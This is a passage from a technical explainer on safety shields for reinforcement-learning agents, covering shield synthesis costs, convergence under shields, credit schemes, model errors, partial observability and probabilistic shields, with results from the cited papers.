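O(k² · 2^(2|R|) · |V|⁴ · |R|²).

|R| is the number of states in the combined automaton for the rules that the design might break, and |V| is the corresponding number for the rules already verified. The formula doesn't include the size of the design, so a shield for a huge processor needs no more resources than one for a small design with the same rules.

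The formula comes from counting game states. The violation monitor has about k · 2^|R| states, because each state pairs a subset of the rule states with a counter value. The third monitor contributes a factor of about |V|, and the automaton for all the rules has |R| · |V| states. The game therefore has k · 2^|R| · |V|² · |R| states, up to a constant factor. The number of transitions is at most the square of the number of states, and solving a safety game takes time linear in the number of states and transitions.

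In 2015, Bloem and colleagues tried their program on an arbiter for the ARM AMBA bus, a connection on a chip that several units share. The arbiter decides which unit may use it. They combined more and more of the arbiter's rules and ran the program on a laptop processor:

| Rule states | Output signals | Smallest k | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 s |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.1 s |
| 12 | 3 | 1 | 0.1 s |
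| 8 | 6 | 2 | 7.8 s |
| 15 | 5 | 2 | 65 s |
| 18 | 4 | 2 | 242 s |
| 12 | 7 | none found | over 1 hour |
| 17 | 6 | none found | over 1 hour |
| 23 | 6 | none found | over 1 hour |

The number of rule states does not reliably predict the running time. One set of rules with 12 states took a tenth of a second, and another of the same size ran for more than an hour. The formula, without its constant factor, gives about 2.4 billion operations for 12 states and k = 1, far more than a laptop could do in a tenth of a second. This bound describes a worst case in which most of the subsets matter, but only six of them ever occur at the crossing.

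One test with the arbiter also shows that k does not capture all the effects of a deviation. A rule forbids any new transfer until a running block of four has finished. A planted bug made the arbiter miscount and start the next block one step early. The shield suppressed the start signal, which took a single deviation. But the arbiter's internal state still recorded a block as under way, so it started nothing else until that block would have ended. The bus lost a whole block, although the shield had interfered for only one step as measured by k.

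### Rules without any finite k

For some rules, the search for k never succeeds. Bloem and colleagues give an example with two output signals, o₁ and o₂. The design has to choose one of two modes at the start and keep it forever:

- Mode 1: o₁ is on and o₂ is off.
- Mode 2: o₁ is off.

Suppose the design begins with both signals on, which fits neither mode. The shield has to pick a mode before it can detect which one the design will follow. Whichever mode it picks, the design may continue in the other forever, and the shield then has to overrule it at every step. A single mistake can therefore lead to an endless deviation, so no finite k is enough. This means a k-stabilising shield can be impossible even when, as here, a controller that obeys the rule is easy to build.

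Raising k step by step can't show that no finite k works, because failure at k = 50 doesn't rule out success at k = 51. An appendix to the 2015 paper replaces the safety game with a Büchi game, which the shield wins by reaching certain states infinitely often, here the states in which the recovery is over. If the shield can win this game, it can win with a strategy that depends only on the current state. Such a strategy gives a fixed bound k, whereas other winning strategies could allow recoveries of 2, 4, 8 and more steps without any bound. Solving this one game therefore settles whether any finite k works.

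For three sets of arbiter rules, the search for a k-stabilising shield ran for over an hour without finishing. In 2015, Bloem and colleagues attributed these time-outs to the number of states and signals. In the 2017 version, they report that no k-stabilising shield exists for any of the three sets, so more computing time would not have produced one.

Their response is the *admissible* shield. It always enforces the safety rule, and where it can guarantee an end to its deviation, it does so in the fewest possible steps. Where it can't, it picks the correction that would end the deviation soonest if the design cooperated. To compute this shield, the program first solves the Büchi game as usual. For states where the shield can't force a recovery, it solves the game again as if the shield also controlled the design and its inputs, and looks for the quickest recovery.

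In the example with two modes, an admissible shield picks one of them. If the design continues in that mode, the deviation ends after one step. Otherwise the deviation never ends, but no other shield could guarantee a shorter one. For the three difficult sets of arbiter rules, the program found admissible shields in 45, 98 and 432 seconds.

These times are for shields with the fail-safe mode, which makes the game smaller but removes the shield's ability to recover from a second violation soon after the first. Without that mode, the same three shields took 66, 129 and 786 seconds, and Bloem and colleagues conclude that the saving isn't worth the loss for the arbiter. The mode saved much more for a 14-state rule outside the arbiter tests, cutting the time from 168 to 5.4 seconds and the circuit from 49,840 gates to 2,901.

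## Does an agent still learn well under a shield?

A shield that keeps a tank from overflowing is of limited use if the agent never learns to save energy. The shield restricts the agent's actions, which changes the experience the agent learns from. Alshiekh and colleagues argue that this doesn't stop a learning algorithm from converging, because an environment with a shield attached is still a Markov decision process.

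### Shield and environment as one process

The states of this *product MDP* are pairs (s, q) of an environment state and a shield state, and it starts in (s_I, q₀). With a preemptive shield, the agent in (s, q) can choose any action in λ(q, f(s)). The transition probabilities are

P′((s, q), a, (s′, q′)) = P(s, a, s′) if q′ = δ(q, (f(s), a)), and 0 otherwise.

The environment's transition probabilities and the rewards stay the same, and the shield's next state is determined once the environment moves. Since the probabilities depend only on the current pair of environment and shield states and the chosen action, this is an ordinary MDP, so any algorithm that converges on all MDPs converges on this one.

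With a post-posed shield, the agent can propose any action, but the outcome depends on the action the shield executes. If the shield replaces action a with b, the product MDP assigns to a the transition probabilities P(s, b, s′) and the reward for b. If the shield chooses the replacement at random, the product MDP averages these over the possible replacements, weighted by their probabilities.

The shield must choose replacements from a fixed distribution, which may depend on s, q and the agent's proposal but not on time. If it replaced "left" with "stop" in the first week of training and with "right" in the second, proposing "left" would have no fixed value for the agent to learn. The argument therefore wouldn't cover training with the predictive shield of Jin and colleagues if that shield picked replacements from a Q-table that was still changing. It also doesn't directly cover shields that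 adapt during training. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports trade-offs between safety and exploration for such shields.

The argument only extends a convergence guarantee that the learning algorithm already has without a shield. Tabular Q-learning, for example, converges on a finite MDP if it keeps trying every action in every state and its step size shrinks at a suitable rate. Learning with deep neural networks has no such general guarantee, with or without a shield.

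An implementation can also break the argument by applying the shield only when the agent chooses an action or only when it updates its table of values. After each step, Q-learning moves its estimate Q(s, a) towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where r is the reward and the maximum runs over the actions available next. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) restricts this maximum to permitted actions. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1 and the table starts at 0. A forbidden action never gets an update, so its value stays at 0, which is higher than the value of any real route to the goal. If the maximum includes that action, the agent expects no further penalty after the next step. For this reason, *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (Rastgoftar, 2026) applies the restriction in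 both places.

### What the agent has to see

The product MDP has (s, q) as its state, so the agent needs to see q as well as s. In the seven-litre tank, suppose the agent sees only that the level is 3 and proposes "close" to a post-posed shield. If the valve has just opened, the shield sends "open" instead and the level may rise by 2 litres. If the valve has been open for longer, the shield lets the agent close it and the level may fall. The agent can't observe why the same proposal at the same level leads to different outcomes. A preemptive shield has a similar problem, because the agent can't tell from the list "open or close" at level 3 whether the valve is currently open.

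The agent is often missing only a little information. The shield for the 100-litre tank has 602 states, but an agent that already sees the level needs only the valve's recent history, which takes one of six values.

Alshiekh and colleagues also describe a case in which the agent doesn't need to see q. This holds when the safety rule needs no memory, like "never collide", and the current label determines the state of the abstraction. The car near the cliff meets both conditions if the agent and the shield both see its position and speed. As long as the environment follows the model, q then adds no information to s, and the product MDP has the same states as the original.

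### The best policy the rule allows

A learning agent that converges may still converge to a poor policy. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that this need not happen. The paper studies safety filters, which do the job of a post-posed shield but work directly on the real, often continuous states instead of a finite abstraction. Its theorem assumes a perfect filter, the counterpart of a minimally interfering shield. It also assumes that training starts in a state from which the agent can stay safe forever, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the environment nor the filter changes over time.

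The idea behind the result fits in two steps:

1. Take any policy that never breaks the rule. The filter changes none of its actions, so it earns the same return with the filter as without. The best return under the filter is therefore at least that of the best safe policy.
2. Whatever the agent proposes, the filter executes only safe actions. The resulting behaviour is itself a safe policy, so it can't earn more than the best one.

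The best return under the filter equals the best safe return, so an agent that comes within ε of one also comes within ε of the other. This holds only if the same filter stays in place after training.

A finite-state shield can fall short of this ideal if its abstraction is too coarse. For example, if the heater runs most cheaply on a nearly full tank, the overcautious shield built from 10-litre cells reduces the agent's reward without improving safety. Even a perfect shield can reduce reward if breaking the rule would earn more. In the lava example, the risky short route had a higher average return than the safe one, and no learning algorithm can make up the difference while obeying the rule.

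### Which action gets the credit?

When a post-posed shield replaces the agent's proposed action, the environment returns a reward for the executed action, and the learning algorithm needs a rule for which action to credit. Alshiekh and colleagues always credit the executed action. For the proposed action, they consider recording either a punishment or the same reward.

Suppose the seven-litre tank is at level 6 with the valve open and free to switch. The shield permits only "close", and closing leads to a return of 10. If the agent proposes "open" and credits the reward for closing to "open", its estimate for "open" also approaches 10, so the final policy may propose either action. With a punishment of 1 for proposing "open", that estimate approaches 9, so an agent that has learned these values perfectly proposes "close".

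Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training with both schemes. Under the first, the final policy may still contain unsafe actions, for example in situations that were rare in training. Under the second, an optimal policy can include unsafe proposals because the shield always replaces them with safe actions.

Krasowski and colleagues compare four schemes:

| Scheme | Action that gets the credit | Reward recorded |
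|---|---|---|
| naive | proposed | reward for the executed action |
| adaption penalty | proposed | the same, minus a penalty |
| safe action | executed | reward for the executed action |
| both | proposed and executed | with the penalty for the proposed action, without it for the executed one |

They used five learning algorithms, with ten runs each, to train a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane to hover at a fixed point. The adaption penalty led to the fewest interventions and the highest reward, which was even higher than the average for agents trained without any safety mechanism. The "safe action" and "both" schemes helped only when the safety mechanism picked the safe action nearest to the one the agent proposed, and they lowered performance when it picked one at random.

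This partly conflicts with the advice of Könighofer and colleagues, who recommend tying the reward to the action the shield chose, because a post-posed shield otherwise disrupts the link between an action and its reward. The right choice probably depends on the algorithm. Off-policy algorithms can learn from actions that the current policy didn't choose, so crediting the executed action works for them. On-policy algorithms assume that the data come from the current policy, and crediting an action that policy never proposed violates the assumption.

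Choosing the nearest safe action also causes what *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls action aliasing. If the largest safe steering angle is 10 degrees, proposals of 11 and 40 degrees both become 10 and earn the same reward, so the agent can't tell that 11 was nearly right. Adding a penalty that grows with the size of the correction makes 40 earn less than 11.

### The experiments of 2018

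Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on small problems, most of which they could solve on a desktop computer with algorithms that were standard at the time:

| Setting | Learner | Time to build the shield | Effect of the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 grid | Q-learning with a table | 2 s | faster learning |
| 15×9 grid | Q-learning with a table | 0.6 s | faster learning, and in one variant a better final path |
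| simulated car | deep Q-network | 2 s | faster learning, no crashes |
| Seaquest | deep Q-network | not reported | no change in performance, no violations |
| water tank | Q-learning and SARSA, a related algorithm | under 1 s | optimal policy reached much sooner |

In both grids, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a given order without hitting a wall. In the smaller grid it also had to leave any bomb after at most two steps, and in the larger one it had to avoid a second robot that circled the centre. Only the unshielded agents received negative rewards.

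Alshiekh and colleagues also compared credit schemes on the larger grid. The only agent to find the optimal path ranked three actions and received no penalty for unsafe ones. Agents that proposed a single action or received penalties settled for a worse path. Penalties helped Krasowski and colleagues' quadrotor, but Alshiekh and colleagues don't explain why they hurt here.

Some of the faster learning in the grids came from extra updates. When the agent proposed an unsafe action, it updated at least two table entries in one step, and up to four if it had ranked three actions. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of avoiding danger from the benefit of making more updates per step.

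The car had to drive clockwise around a block in a field of 480 by 480 pixels, moving 3 pixels per step. The shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. Without the shield, the car improved over time but was still crashing when the experiment ended.

In Seaquest, an Atari game, the agent steers a submarine that collects divers. The shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing without divers while it had enough oxygen. The agent saw only the screen, while the shield read the quantities it needed from the simulator. The shield didn't affect how well the agent played, perhaps because its two rules apply only to when the submarine surfaces.

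Alshiekh and colleagues don't say how many training runs lie behind their curves, so small differences between them may be chance.

### A drone with a pursuer

Könighofer and colleagues published a cleaner demonstration in November 2025. An agent steers a delivery drone across a grid of buildings towards a target. A second drone is also flying, and in the shield's model it actively tries to cause a collision. The preemptive shield therefore gives an absolute guarantee that holds whatever the second drone does.

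Könighofer and colleagues trained the agent with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used deep learning algorithm, using a version that accepts a list of forbidden actions. The agent received a reward for reaching the target, a penalty for a collision and a small penalty for each step. They used the software's default settings and averaged the results of five runs.

The shielded agent never collided and converged in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and reached a similar reward, but only after many violations. Könighofer and colleagues plot these violations on a scale up to 1,500 over roughly 120,000 steps.

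They attribute the faster learning to the shield handling the hard part of the task, which is avoiding the second drone. The shielded agent also started with more information, because its shield contained a model of how both drones move, which the unshielded agent had to learn by crashing. The experiment shows how much such a model helps a learner, and it should help less on tasks that are hard for other reasons.

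### When a shield speeds learning up, and when it slows it down

A crash usually ends a training episode, so an agent that crashes often will rarely get far enough to find the goal. According to *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025), shields lead to longer episodes, which improves learning when rewards are rare.

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a second mechanism. The paper studies *masking*, which gives invalid actions probability zero, as a preemptive shield does. Invalid actions here include both unsafe and pointless ones, such as "descend" where there are no stairs.

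Imagine an agent in a long corridor with a staircase at the end. In the corridor, "descend" is useless, so every update makes it less likely. The network uses many of the same internal features for the corridor and the staircase, so the probability of "descend" also falls at the staircase, which the agent hasn't reached yet. Zabounidis and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this probability after T updates is at most

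e^(−K_T) / n,

where n is the number of actions and K_T adds up the effects of the updates so far. With masking, the corridor produces no such updates.

In Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, the agent's probability of choosing "descend" at a staircase fell from about 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames of training without masking. It stayed below 0.01 for over 100 million frames. The final scores were close, at 45.6 with masking and 43.9 without, so masking mainly saved training time.

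Shielding can also slow learning. Könighofer and colleagues warn that a restrictive shield may keep the agent from exploring enough to find the best policy, and that visiting unsafe states can help an agent generalise and learn its task. In their experiment with wind, an agent whose shield ruled out all risk ended with a lower reward than agents whose shields allowed a little risk.

The theorem of Oh and colleagues answers only part of this objection, because it concerns the final policy and not how long learning takes. Their experiments suggest that the effect on learning speed depends on the task. They trained a simulated car either to drive fast along a circle inside a square wall or to reach a goal among pillars, using five random seeds and two learned approximations of a perfect filter. One filter checked each action by simulating whether the car could still stop, and it allowed no violations.

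In the circle task, the car learned much faster with this filter than without it and ended with a higher return. Driving faster there brings the car closer to the wall, so an unfiltered agent often explores dangerous actions. In the goal task, where the shortest path is often clear, the filter affected learning speed much less, and the final return was about the same.

Safety filters can also add computing time. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, trained simulated drones with a filter that solves an optimisation problem at every step. Filtering, combined with starting each episode in a state the filter could certify as safe, let the drones reach 80% of their final return in a tenth of the steps. But each step took about five times as long with all the paper's training changes applied. This slowdown matters in a fast simulator, but less on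 a real drone, where limiting the number of flights is more important. A finite-state shield uses a table lookup, which adds little time to each step.

### What the agent does without its shield

An agent that never experiences a forbidden action may never learn to avoid it. Zabounidis and colleagues tested this by training agents with a mask that blocked invalid actions, then removing it. In Craftax, the score of their strongest type of masked agent fell from 45.6 to −0.9. In a corridor of the game MiniHack, which the agent had solved almost perfectly, the score fell from 1.0 to 0.3. Because the mask had always blocked invalid actions, the network had not learned to recognise which actions were valid.

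Their remedy is to train the network to predict the mask as an extra task. In Craftax, an agent that used its own predictions in place of the mask scored 43.2. The predictions are about 99% accurate, which is enough to play a game well but does not prove safety.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured the same dependence in drones that had to fly a figure-eight. The permitted area was 5% smaller than the figure, so a drone that followed the path exactly would break the rule. During training, they subtracted a penalty that grew with the size of each correction, and they varied its weight. The highest possible return was 250:

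| Training | Return with the filter | Return without it |
|---|---|---|
| no filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

In the first row, engineers added a filter to a policy that was already trained. The return dropped by about a tenth because the drone kept heading out of the permitted area and the filter kept pulling it back. Drones trained with the filter got higher returns under it and mostly flew more smoothly.

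Drones trained with a small penalty relied on the filter so heavily that they could hardly fly the figure without it. A penalty weight of 10 removed this dependence on average and lowered returns under the filter by only about 3 points, but returns without the filter varied much more from flight to flight.

The usual answer to an agent's dependence on its shield is to leave the shield on, as Alshiekh and colleagues and Oh and colleagues both assume. This also makes sense for an agent that learned without a shield, since Krasowski and colleagues' unshielded agents still broke the safety rule after their training had converged. But a shield can fail, for instance when a sensor breaks, and an agent that depends on it then provides no backup. A penalty during training provides only a weak one. All of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' drones broke the limits without the filter, though those trained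 with a high penalty did so less often.

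## What happens when the model of the environment is wrong, missing or only partly observed?

The shield for the 100-litre tank assumes that at most 2 litres flow in per second. Suppose the water pressure rises and the inflow reaches 3 litres per second while nobody draws hot water. At level 93 the shield lets the agent open the valve, and one second later the level is 96. The abstraction automaton accepts only 93, 94 or 95 as the next label, so it enters its error state and the game counts as won. From then on the shield permits every action. If the agent leaves the valve open, as the switching rule requires, the tank overflows two seconds later.

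A smaller error is harder to detect. At 2.4 litres per second, the level rises from 93.0 to 95.4 and then to 97.8, and the labels 95 and 97 both fit the model. The next level is 100.2, so the automaton rejects the trace in the same step that the tank overflows. The correctness proof does not cover either overflow.

### Fallback actions and safety margins

In the first case, closing the valve at 96 litres would have prevented the flood but caused some wear. The shield permits closing the valve, but also leaving it open. A designer can rule that out without changing the proof. The game is already won at that point, so the shield may offer any non-empty list of actions, including one with only a fallback such as "close". The game can't determine which fallback is best, because that depends on what went wrong. For example, closing doesn't help if the valve is stuck.

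In the second case a fallback comes too late, but a margin would help. If the model allows for 3 litres per second, three steps can add 9 litres, so the shield forbids opening the valve above level 90 instead of 93. This prevents both floods and restricts the agent very little. Margins become restrictive when many quantities are uncertain at once, because the shield must allow for the worst combination.

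A shield can give an absolute guarantee only if its model includes every possible transition, and data alone can't supply such a model. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that even if a transition never occurs in a large sample, a confidence interval can't prove it impossible without an assumed minimum probability for every transition that exists. A shield with a complete list of transitions can therefore give an absolute guarantee even when the current state is hidden, while one that depends on estimates from data can give a statistical guarantee at best.

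### Hidden states

In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent's observations may not reveal the state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) handles this by tracking the *belief support*, the set of all states that fit the observations and actions so far. After each step, the program collects every possible successor of the states in the set and drops those that could not have produced the new observation. The shield permits an action only if every belief support that could follow is still winning. For example, if there may be a gas leak, the shield stops a robot from switching on the light until an observation rules the leak out.

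If the rule only lists states to avoid, the guarantee is absolute as long as the model contains every transition of the real environment. (The sentence introducing this theorem reverses the condition, but the definition before it is correct.) If the agent must also reach a goal, the model has to contain exactly the real transitions, because an extra one might be the model's only route to the goal. Carr and colleagues note that with a still weaker model, a shield with the same hard guarantee is generally impossible.

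Agents given the belief support as an extra input, but no shield, still made unsafe choices, because knowing the possible current states isn't enough to predict what an action can lead to.

### Late observations

Because of sensor and network delays, a shield may have to judge an action by an old observation. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) assumes a worst-case delay of δ steps. The shield stores the last state it received and the δ actions since then. It permits another action only if the agent can stay safe whatever the environment did in the meantime, with later observations subject to the same delay.

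When the 100-litre tank's valve is open and free to switch, a shield with current readings has to close it at 98 litres. If the reading is one second old and the valve has been open since, the level may have risen by another 2 litres, so the shield has to close the valve at a reading of 96.

Adding all possible sequences of pending actions to the game would make its size grow exponentially with the delay δ. The program avoids much of this growth by first solving the game for a delay of one step and removing the states from which the agent can't win, then doing the same for two steps, and so on. This works because a state that is lost under a short delay is also lost under a longer one.

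Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested their shields in CARLA, a driving simulator, using half-second time steps. In their model, a pedestrian can move 1 metre per step, so with a three-step delay the pedestrian may be 3 metres from the observed position. Shields built for longer delays braked earlier. Computing the pedestrian shield took 0.8 seconds for no delay and 119 seconds for a three-step delay.

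The shields prevented every collision in these tests, but the pedestrian game occasionally entered states in which no action was safe and the safety proof no longer applied. Cano Córdoba and colleagues attribute these states to rounding in the discrete model, even though they had deliberately overestimated acceleration and underestimated braking power. With a sound model, the shield would have kept the game out of such states.

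### Several agents that can't communicate

When several agents act at once, each agent's choice is hidden from the others. If two robots stand next to the same free cell, either may enter it, but not both. A shield that lets each robot either enter or wait therefore permits a collision.

*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) starts with one finite-state machine for the whole group. It outputs a list of actions for each agent, such that any combination of choices from these lists is safe. In the example, one robot would get {enter, wait} and the other only {wait}. The program then builds a local machine for each agent, which tracks every state the group machine could be in, given that agent's own observations. The local machine permits only actions that are on the agent's list in all of these states. If there are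 none, it outputs a special symbol for "shield failure", and safety is no longer guaranteed.

The tests used random 4 × 4 grids with nine obstacles and two robots that moved at random. Without a shield, they collided in 73% of runs. With the less restrictive of two shields, they never collided, and the results depended on how far they could see:

| Shield | Range of view | Shield failure | Both robots reach their targets |
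|---|---|---|---|
| less restrictive | 2 cells | 0% | 93% |
| less restrictive | 1 cell | 0% | 91% |
| less restrictive | own cell only | 33% | 30% |
| cautious | 2 cells | 0% | 5% |

The cautious shield never failed, but it often made the robots stay where they were. With three robots and a view of one cell, the less restrictive shield failed in 41% of runs.

### Mistakes in perception

Building a shield for a POMDP requires a list of the observations each state can produce, and nobody can write such a list for camera images. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a neural network that returns a set of possible states for each image. A statistical method called conformal prediction sets the size of these sets, using labelled images that the network was not trained on, so that they contain the true state with a chosen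 probability 1 − α, called the *coverage*. The shield permits an action only if it is safe for every state in the set.

The coverage applies to one image at a time. With α = 0.05 and a trip of 30 images, the set leaves out the true state 1.5 times on average. The probability of at least one such miss in T images can be as high as Tα, so even α = 0.005 limits it to 15% for the whole trip. Not every miss causes harm, since the permitted actions may also be safe in the true state.

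Coverage is also an average over images like those used for calibration. A network with 95% coverage overall might reach 99% in sunshine and far less in fog. The shield makes this worse by changing where the agent goes and therefore which images it takes. For this reason, Scarbro and colleagues don't claim to have proved a guarantee even for single steps. They suggest collecting new calibration images under the shield and repeating the procedure, but leave this to future work.

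In an experiment by Scarbro and colleagues, a simulated robot had to follow the centreline of an airport taxiway for up to 30 steps. It generally failed less often when the shield used a set of possible states than when it used only the network's single best guess. But a larger set leaves fewer actions that are safe in every state, and sometimes none, in which case the robot is stuck. At 95% coverage, the robot completed more runs than with the single-guess shield, but at 99% and 99.5% it got stuck so often that it completed fewer. The researchers list possible fallbacks for a stuck robot, such as taking another image, halting or alerting a human operator, but they didn't test them.

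### Uncertain probabilities

Errors in the model's transition probabilities matter only for shields that allow a small probability ν of breaking the rule. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build such a shield from samples. For each state and action, their program counts how often each next state occurred and computes a confidence interval for the probability of that transition.

Suppose a robot takes an action 100 times and never slips. The 95% interval for the probability of slipping is then 0 to 3.6%, and after 10,000 tries without a slip it is 0 to 0.04%. But the intervals for all transitions have to be correct at the same time. With 1,000 possible transitions and an overall confidence of 95%, each interval may be wrong with a probability of only 0.00005, which raises the upper limit after 100 tries to about 10%.

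The shield assumes that an adversary may pick any values inside the intervals for the unknown probabilities. It also tracks a *violation budget*, the amount of risk left, which starts at ν. The agent may choose how to divide the budget among the possible next states, but the expected budget after the step must not exceed the current one, even for the worst probabilities. The intervals contain the true probabilities with 95% confidence, and if they do, every policy that the shield permits breaks the rule with probability at most ν.

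Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested this on two variants each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs and Pacman. Their shields met the safety threshold. Shields built from the observed frequencies without intervals earned high rewards but often missed the threshold with small and medium samples. The intervals make the shield more cautious, so the agent earned less when there were few samples, and in a slippery version of Pacman the intervals were at first too wide for any shield to exist. The safety figures come from 15 test episodes and three random seeds, which are too few to measure a small risk precisely, so the proof is better evidence of safety than the plots.

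The samples came from a simulator that can try every action in every state, including the dangerous ones.

### Learning the model while acting

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* does not use such a simulator. It assumes that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The program counts transitions while the agent trains and by default rebuilds the shield every 1,000 episodes.

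Suppose the data put the risk of an action between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the lower figure and allows it. At the start there are no data, so a robust shield would block nearly every action. It instead allows the actions whose estimated probability of staying safe is within 0.01 of the best available.

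A robust shield can also prevent the agent from gathering the data needed to relax it, because it treats an untried action like one known to be risky. In two of the paper's five test environments, agents that explored only within the shield missed better routes. The paper's solution is to let the agent ignore the shield in 5% of its steps and pick any action at random. Those steps have no protection, which is hard to accept if a single violation would destroy the machine.

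The results are mixed. In the "crossroads" task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a small risk at each of 100 steps. Without a shield, the final policy was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes. The adaptive shield lowered this to zero, but the reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12. In an aircraft task, however, the final policy was still unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, above the shield's limit of 5%. The shield there relied mostly on its fallback. Frequently flown routes looked safer than unfamiliar ones because their intervals were narrower, so the shield kept the agent on an imperfect route.

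*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) restricts exploration to what the shield allows. The method starts from a small set of states already known to be safe and enlarges it as data come in. It generalises from visited states to similar ones by assuming a *linear MDP*, in which every transition probability is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action, with unknown weights.

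For each state in a candidate set, their program estimates the probability of staying in the set for N steps, then subtracts a margin that is larger where relevant data are scarce. It removes the states whose reduced estimate is below 1 − ε and repeats the process until the set stops shrinking. The resulting set may look safe by chance, so it must pass a test on fresh data before the shield uses it. If it passes, then with confidence η, the agent can stay in the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε from any state in it.

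The choice of N matters because with N = 1 and ε = 0.01, the guarantee for 100 steps is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Hashimoto and colleagues also warn that the confidence level doesn't carry over to a long series of shield updates that reuse the same data.

The method was tested on a car that has to build up momentum to climb a hill, with 30 runs per setting. With a deep Q-network, the shield raised the number of runs that stayed entirely within the safe region from 9 to 30, and the number that reached the goal from 23 to 28. With SARSA, safe runs also rose from 9 to 30, but runs that reached the goal fell from 23 to 20. The linear model can't fit the car's deterministic motion exactly with the 108 features used, so these safety results are experimental and don't follow from the theorem.

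### Repairing a false assumption

Sometimes the model's logical structure is wrong, which better probabilities would not fix. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* addresses this case. GR(1), short for Generalized Reactivity of rank 1, is a restricted form of temporal logic in which a specification consists of assumptions about the environment and guarantees the system must meet if those assumptions hold. The restriction lets a program compute a controller in polynomial time. Because the assumptions are explicit formulas, a monitor can check them at run time.

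The paper's main example is a mine pump that must run in the step after high water, to prevent flooding, and must be off in the step after methane appears, to prevent an explosion. The designer assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two guarantees conflict and no action is safe.

When the monitor detects such a violation, the system pauses the agent and repairs the specification:

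1. A learning program weakens the assumptions just enough to fit what happened.
2. A second program checks whether the system can still meet all its guarantees.
3. If it can't, the learning program weakens the guarantees too.
4. The second program computes a new shield.

For the mine, the repaired rule requires pumping after high water only if there is no methane. The repaired specification is proven to always have a winning strategy and to let the agent continue from its current state. This guarantee is absolute, but the rule it covers may be weaker than the original. The mine may now flood while methane is present.

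The tank could need the same kind of concession. After a rise of 3 litres, a repair could raise the assumed maximum inflow to 3 litres per second. But if the tank already holds 96 litres and the valve is due to stay open for two more seconds, it could flood unless the repair also waives the switching rule. With an inflow of 2.4 litres per second, the monitor would detect the problem only when the tank overflowed, too late for any repair of the formula to help.

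In the mine experiment, a fixed shield let the agent's action through whenever the guarantees conflicted, much as the tank's shield does once the environment no longer matches the model. The fixed shield met its guarantees throughout training but failed every test in which the assumption was false. The repaired shield succeeded every time, as judged by the repaired rule.

The second experiment used Seaquest, where the submarine's oxygen ran out twice as fast as assumed below a certain level. The repair kept the rule that oxygen must never run out and dropped only the requirement to reach certain depths. The repaired shield succeeded in all test episodes, while the unrepaired one failed in all of them. The repaired shield's average reward was 58.8, against 75.6 for a shield built in advance from the corrected rule, though both figures varied a lot between runs.

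Searching for a repair can be slow when the specification is large. A game or a simulated mine can wait until the new shield is ready, but a car on the road needs a safe fallback action in the meantime.

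## Can a shield allow a small risk?

Suppose the brakes of the car approaching the cliff fail once in every hundred presses. In a safety game, the environment decides whether the brakes work, so it can make them fail every time. The car then goes over the edge whatever the agent does, and the winning region contains only states in which the car is already standing still. The result would be the same with one failure in a billion presses, because the game does not include probabilities.

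Könighofer and colleagues see the same problem with sensors and actuators. A model without failures is too optimistic, but a shield designed for constant failures is too cautious to be useful. Tolerating harm with a small probability ν makes a shield possible where the game yields none, but some of the guarantees of absolute shields no longer hold.

### The smallest risk the agent can still achieve

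Let "harm" mean reaching a state in which the safety rule is broken. (The states here include the state of the specification automaton, so this covers rules with memory.) The minimal probability of harm m_h(s) is the probability of harm within the next h steps if the agent starts in s and behaves as safely as it can. It follows from three rules:

- m_h(s) = 1 if s is an unsafe state.
- m₀(s) = 0 for every other state.
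- m_h(s) = min_a r_h(s, a) for every other state if h ≥ 1, where r_h(s, a) = Σ_{s′} P(s, a, s′) · m_{h−1}(s′).

The number r_h(s, a) is the risk of action a, assuming the agent makes the safest choices afterwards. Dynamic programming computes all values for h = 1, uses them to compute the values for h = 2, and so on. Its running time grows linearly with the number of states, the number of actions and h.

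Suppose that each press of the car's brake fails with probability 0.01, and that the car then keeps its speed for that step. At speed 5 with 10 free cells, all five presses have to work, so the minimal risk is 1 − 0.99⁵, about 0.049. With 12 free cells it is about 0.030. With 15 free cells the car can still stop in time after one failure at any speed, and the risk drops to about 0.0009.

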